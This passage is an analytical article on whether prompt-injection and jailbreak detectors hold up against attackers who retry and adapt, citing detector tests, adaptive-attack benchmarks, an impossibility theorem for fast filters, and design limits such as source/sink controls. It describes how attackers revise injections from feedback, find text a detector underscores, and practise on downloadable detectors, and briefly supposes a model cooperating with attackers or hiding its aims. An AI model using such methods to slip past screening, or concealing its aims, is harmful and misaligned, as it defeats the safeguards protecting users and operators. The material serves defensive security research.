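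Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. Attack and defence overlap heavily in cybersecurity, and much of the work is ordinary programming, which may explain the difference. But Anthropic had also spent several weeks that summer correcting the biology detector, so the difference may partly reflect how much work each detector had received.

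Anthropic now lets security specialists and life-science organisations apply for verification, which gives them access with fewer restrictions. Verification provides some information missing from the conversation about who is asking and why. But an agent that reads email from strangers can't ask each sender to apply for verification.

A false alarm also does less harm when another model can answer. A student whose biology question goes to Opus still gets a reply, usually a good one, so a wide safety margin is tolerable. Passing a suspicious email to a weaker model would not protect against an attack, because the weaker model could still follow the malicious instruction in it.

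## Does the task favour the attacker?

The arguments that the task favours the attacker each have some merit, but the defender also has advantages. Security engineers often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Applied to detectors, the argument is that the defender has to choose a detector first, and the attacker can then look for text that gets past it, trying as often as necessary and learning from each failure. A theorem from 2025 shows that under certain conditions no fast filter can work at all.

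### Trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The attacker fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. A detector lowers *p*, which is the share of attacks it misses multiplied by the chance that a missed attack works on the agent. But to keep the attacker's overall chance below 5% over 64 attempts, *p* would have to be below 0.08%.

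The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. If half of all targets are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time, the average *p* is still 1%, but 500 attempts on each target break only half of them, not the 99% the formula gives. The formula overstates the attacker's success whenever targets differ in vulnerability, because later attempts increasingly go to the targets that are hardest to break.

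Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what happens when vulnerability varies more smoothly. They studied jailbreaks of models, without a separate detector, and gave each harmful request its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. After many attempts *N*, the share of requests that the attacker has still not got answered is approximately

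C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share falls as a power of *N*, which is much slower than the exponential fall in the simple formula. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the average chance on the first attempt is about 9%.

| Attempts per request | Simple formula | With unequal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
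| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

Real jailbreaks fitted this pattern well. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One type of jailbreak succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. A defence that does better than another in a test with one attempt per request may therefore do worse against an attacker who keeps trying.

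Attempts on different victims can also succeed or fail together. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If it works on one in a thousand agents, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one victim. But if all thousand people use the same agent, the email may well work on many of them or on none.

### Many attempts against a detector

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has data on repeated attempts with and without a detector. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models. It made 200 attempts per scenario. The detector was a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The last column applies the simple formula to the success rate with the detector.

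| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, no detector | Scenarios broken, no detector | Successful attempts, with detector | Scenarios broken, with detector | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5, first attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
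| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Against the first attacker, the detector did better than the formula predicts, because the attacker's successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Against the stronger attacker, it stopped four out of five attempts on Opus 5 that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still broke every scenario. The detector would therefore greatly help an operator who wants to reduce the number of successful attempts, but it would make no difference to whether a determined attacker eventually gets in.

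Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used for the evaluation and real attackers usually don't know the details of their target. The Fable 5.1 rows also mostly describe another model, because Anthropic's cybersecurity detector redirected most of the requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Those requests may have been easier, but the cybersecurity detector seems to have sent work to a model that was more vulnerable to the attacks another detector was meant to stop.

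### Learning from failure

The attacker in those tests did not adapt to the newer models. Chen and colleagues, who built the BrowseSafe++ collection of injections from live websites, tested an attacker that did adapt. They used the 1,024 tasks of their stricter agent test, which counts only attacks that achieve their whole goal. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection. After a failure, it received feedback on the agent's behaviour and revised the injection.

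The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on which of seven agents they targeted. Revising them raised the rates to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The table shows four of the agents, including those with the lowest and highest rates after revision.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | Goals that only change the answer | Goals that change stored data or settings |
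|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 but failed more than twice as often once the attacker could revise them. The static test therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order for an operator who expects adaptive attackers.

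These agents had no separate detector. Chen and colleagues ran the Gemini agent again with BrowseSafe-Guard, their small trained detector, screening each page. When it flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead and continued its task. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the original attacked pages, close to its score in the ordinary detection test. Yet after 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector.

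The simple formula is wrong here too, but in the opposite direction. The next table starts from the guarded agent's first-attempt rate of 1.37%. The last column, calculated from the published totals, shows the average chance of success per attempt on tasks the attacker had not yet broken.

| Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Measured success | Chance per attempt in this stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
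| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 10% | 60.4% | 12% (attempts 2 to 8) |
| 16 | 20% | 69.6% | 3.3% (attempts 9 to 16) |
| 64 | 59% | 84.2% | 1.4% (attempts 17 to 64) |

The chance of success per attempt rose about ninefold once the attacker began revising, because the attacker was learning. It then fell because the easy tasks had run out and the remaining ones were harder. The attacker was still making progress at the end, so 84% is probably not the maximum.

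The results after eight attempts are a little more encouraging for an operator, with attack success at 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it. But by then, most of the protection measured in the static test had disappeared. The attacker, however, received unusually good feedback, including which parts of its goal it had not yet achieved. A real attacker who plants text on a website may never find out how an agent responded.

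*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how much of the attacker's gain comes from learning rather than from having more attempts. One language model attacked another over up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started each round afresh. Across 945 contests, attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in between 7.9% (against Claude Opus 4.6) and 16.8% (against Gemini 2.5 Pro).

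Jain and colleagues then took away the attacker's memory in three of the 21 scenarios. The attacker had won 13 of 36 contests with memory but won none without it, although it still had 15 attempts per contest, or about 540 in total. This suggests that feedback matters far more than persistence, at least in those scenarios. As in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, no detector screened the input, so the experiment doesn't show how well a detector would withstand these attacks.

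In *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found that stronger adaptive attacks could get past them.

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for such failures in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*. Many detectors are language models, so they share the weaknesses of the models they protect. They instead propose a classifier that compares sentences for agreement and contradiction. It doesn't generate text, so it cannot follow instructions. Their explanation fits judges better than it fits BrowseSafe-Guard, which also returns only a score. Of the 862 attacks that beat the guarded agent, 848 were on pages that BrowseSafe-Guard had passed as clean. An attacker can evidently beat a detector by finding text that it scores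 too low, without making it obey instructions.

### A theorem about filters

These experiments don't show whether a better detector could have stopped the attacks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that in some cases no sufficiently fast detector could. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter's developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't inspect the model's internals once the filter is in use.

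The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough that the filter can't rely on a short list of acceptable ones. It also uses a standard assumption from cryptography, that some calculations take a long time and have no shortcut. Under these assumptions, for any source of varied innocent prompts there exist a model and a set of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output, but that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

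In terms of error rates, this means that for every such filter

|detection rate − false-positive rate| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. A filter that passes 99% of innocent prompts would also pass about 99% of the adversarial ones, and its AUROC would be close to 0.5. The earlier argument about claims that nobody can verify has a similar result for a different reason. There, the text lacks the information needed to separate honest users from attackers. Here, the information is in the prompt, but the filter doesn't have enough computing time to extract it.

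The theorem is limited as a guide to practice because it establishes only that "there exist" models with this property. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for the proof, and they acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". They did not prove that Claude, GPT or any other model in use has the property, nor did they estimate how often real attacks would escape real filters.

Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have often turned into real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when attackers used it to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take their result seriously. But they also conclude that filtering harmful prompts without access to a model's internals is "in principle, impossible", which goes further than their theorem.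 The theorem rules out a method of building filters that works for every model, so a filter for one particular model could still work well.

The assumption about speed is realistic, because operators want screening to use little compute and often choose detectors far smaller than the model. The proof would not apply to a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, since a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model, and one who didn't would have to find a way to make it safe.

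That objection makes sense in the case it addresses, where the developer distrusts the model. With prompt injection, the developer usually trusts the model more than the text it reads. A second copy of the model with different instructions can then be useful, because models often flag injections that they would follow while working on a task. The copy would cost roughly as much to run as the agent, and an attacker could still try to manipulate it, but the theorem doesn't rule out this defence. The theorem also doesn't cover probes that read the protected model's activations, because these use the results of the model's own computation.

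Ball and colleagues also prove two stronger results, which show that even a filter with far more computing time fails when the model cooperates with the attacker. They consider such cooperation uncommon today, but it could matter if someone had tampered with a model or if a model concealed its aims.

Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter that reads both the prompt and the model's reply can recognise harmful replies, even one that runs for longer than the model. But they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result therefore matters less for explicit weapons instructions than for, say, a complex business plan whose discriminatory effect nobody notices at first.

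### What the defender has in return

An attack has to get past the detector and still work on the target. If these were independent, the chance of doing both would be the product of the two separate chances. Chen and colleagues' figures for the first attempt allow a rough check. The original injections succeeded on 4.00% of tasks against the unguarded Gemini agent, and BrowseSafe-Guard let 5.47% of the attacked pages through. Multiplying the two gives 0.22%, or about two of the 1,024 tasks, but the measured rate was 1.37%, or 14 tasks.

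The injections the detector missed may have been unusually effective. Blocking a page can also achieve the attacker's goal, for instance when that goal is to disrupt the task. Over the whole test, 14 attacks succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, and some of these may account for the surprising first-attempt figure.

Disguising a harmful request can also spoil the answer, as Cunningham and colleagues found, though this matters less for injections.

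Models vary widely in how well they resist injections. Gray Swan tested models on 1,804 injections that it chose because they had worked on several models. With 15 attempts, an attacker would have succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most of the other non-Anthropic frontier models. The Claude models in this test had no injection detector, although other detectors could still hand a request to an older model.

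Attacks also often fail when reused, especially against a different model. Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each of their three defending models. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials and on a different one in 11.8%. Practising on a different system therefore helps an attacker much less than practising privately on the target system. Transfer also varied widely between models. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

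#### Checking actions

A defender can check what the agent does as well as what it reads. In Anthropic's "auto mode", probes inspect incoming text and a separate classifier can block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Fable 5 failed once, after handing the session to Opus 4.8. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded in 10 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 18 against Fable 5.

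This is the best result for a combined defence in these tests, but the attackers developed their injections against the older Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for auto mode. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that both layers miss, so the advantage could shrink, as BrowseSafe-Guard's did. Checking actions also can't help when the attacker only wants to distort an answer.

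#### Seeing the attempts

A provider sees attempts across its whole service and can suspend accounts that keep triggering alarms. Anthropic gives this as one reason real attackers get fewer attempts than its test attackers did. The defender couldn't suspend anyone in any of the adaptive experiments above, but a simple model shows how much suspensions could matter.

Suppose each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability *s*, triggers an alarm with probability *d*, and otherwise fails quietly. Quiet failures change nothing, so the next event that matters is an alarm with probability d/(s + d). If the provider suspends the attacker after *m* alarms, then

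chance of success before suspension = 1 − (d/(s + d))^m

With *s* at 2% and *d* at 50%, the attacker succeeds 4% of the time if the provider suspends the account at the first alarm, 32% if it waits for the tenth, and 98% if it waits for the hundredth. An attacker who can easily open new accounts effectively raises *m*. The provider can't set *m* very low, because false alarms would then lock out honest users.

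Suspending accounts works better against harmful requests than against injections, because the person making a harmful request is a user of the service. Someone who plants injections may have no account to suspend, although the provider could block a website or sender after repeated alarms. If the detector can be downloaded, as Prompt Guard 2 can, the attacker may also practise on a private copy, where the provider sees no alarms.

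Remembering earlier attempts can also help a model defend itself. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate in three scenarios fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It was lower still, at 14.8%, when the attacker was given instructions suited to a continuing conversation. Each figure comes from only 54 contests. An email agent would have trouble using this advantage when the attempts arrive from apparently unrelated senders.

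Scale helps the defender in another way, because attackers who want many victims tend to reuse the same text. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the public web came from a few dozen templates. Once a provider has found one copy, it can block the others. It can also retrain its detector, as Anthropic did after the Amazon researchers' report. But attackers don't necessarily have to start over after an update. Gray Swan's attacker, trained only on earlier Claude models, still broke most of the coding scenarios on Opus 5.

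#### Raising the price

Even a detector that attackers eventually get past forces them to make more attempts. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts per task from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each task the attacker never broke as 64 attempts. In the test of Opus 5 with the stronger attacker, the detector raised the average number of attempts per success from 1.1 to 5.5. These increases would matter a lot to a person writing each attack by hand, but much less to someone whose software can make another attempt for very little money.

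Attacks can also take people a lot of effort, as in the prize contest for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. The red-teamers had a strong incentive to adapt and still mostly failed, so attacking after the defence is in place does not guarantee success.

### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that reliable detection is mathematically impossible is too strong for the systems in use today, because the theorem is about the existence of certain models and filters much weaker than those models. But there is good evidence that a detector's score on static attacks greatly overstates the protection it gives when the detector doesn't change and the attacker gets informative feedback and many unpunished attempts. In the one test here that let an attacker revise injections against an agent with a separate detector, the detector stopped about 95% of the original pages but reduced the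 attacker's eventual successes by only about a tenth.

Whether repeated attempts give the attacker an overall advantage depends on how the harm is distributed. If a single success would be catastrophic, as with a weapon or the theft of a company's most sensitive files, the attacker needs to succeed only once, so the right measure is their chance of doing so over the whole campaign. If the harm is spread over many small incidents, as with spam, a detector that stops 80% of attempts can prevent most of the damage even though some attacks always get through.

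### Designs that limit the damage

Some designs reduce what an attacker gains from a successful manipulation, so they depend less on recognising it. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie convincingly, so a sensible company caps the refunds each worker can give instead of relying on workers to spot every lie.

OpenAI applies this by looking for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both. An agent that only summarises emails doesn't need a tool for sending them, and without one it couldn't follow a hidden instruction to forward tax documents.

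When the agent does need both, the application can control the connection between them. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks whether the agent is about to transmit something it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. This still requires detection, but of data movement rather than the writer's intent, so polite or official-sounding wording in the injection doesn't affect the check.

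Chen and colleagues list other designs of this kind, including isolation, information-flow control and constrained planning. Isolation keeps parts of a system apart, so that manipulating one doesn't give the attacker control of the rest. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. With constrained planning, an agent can decide which actions a task needs before it reads any outside text, so that the text can't add new ones. This makes the agent less flexible, because a user may want it to act on something it finds in an email, such as a legitimate request from a manager.

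These designs protect an agent's actions better than its answers. Restricting an agent's tools won't stop it from writing a misleading summary or repeating a false claim, because neither requires a dangerous tool. In Chen and colleagues' test with BrowseSafe-Guard, attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer still succeeded 91.29% of the time.
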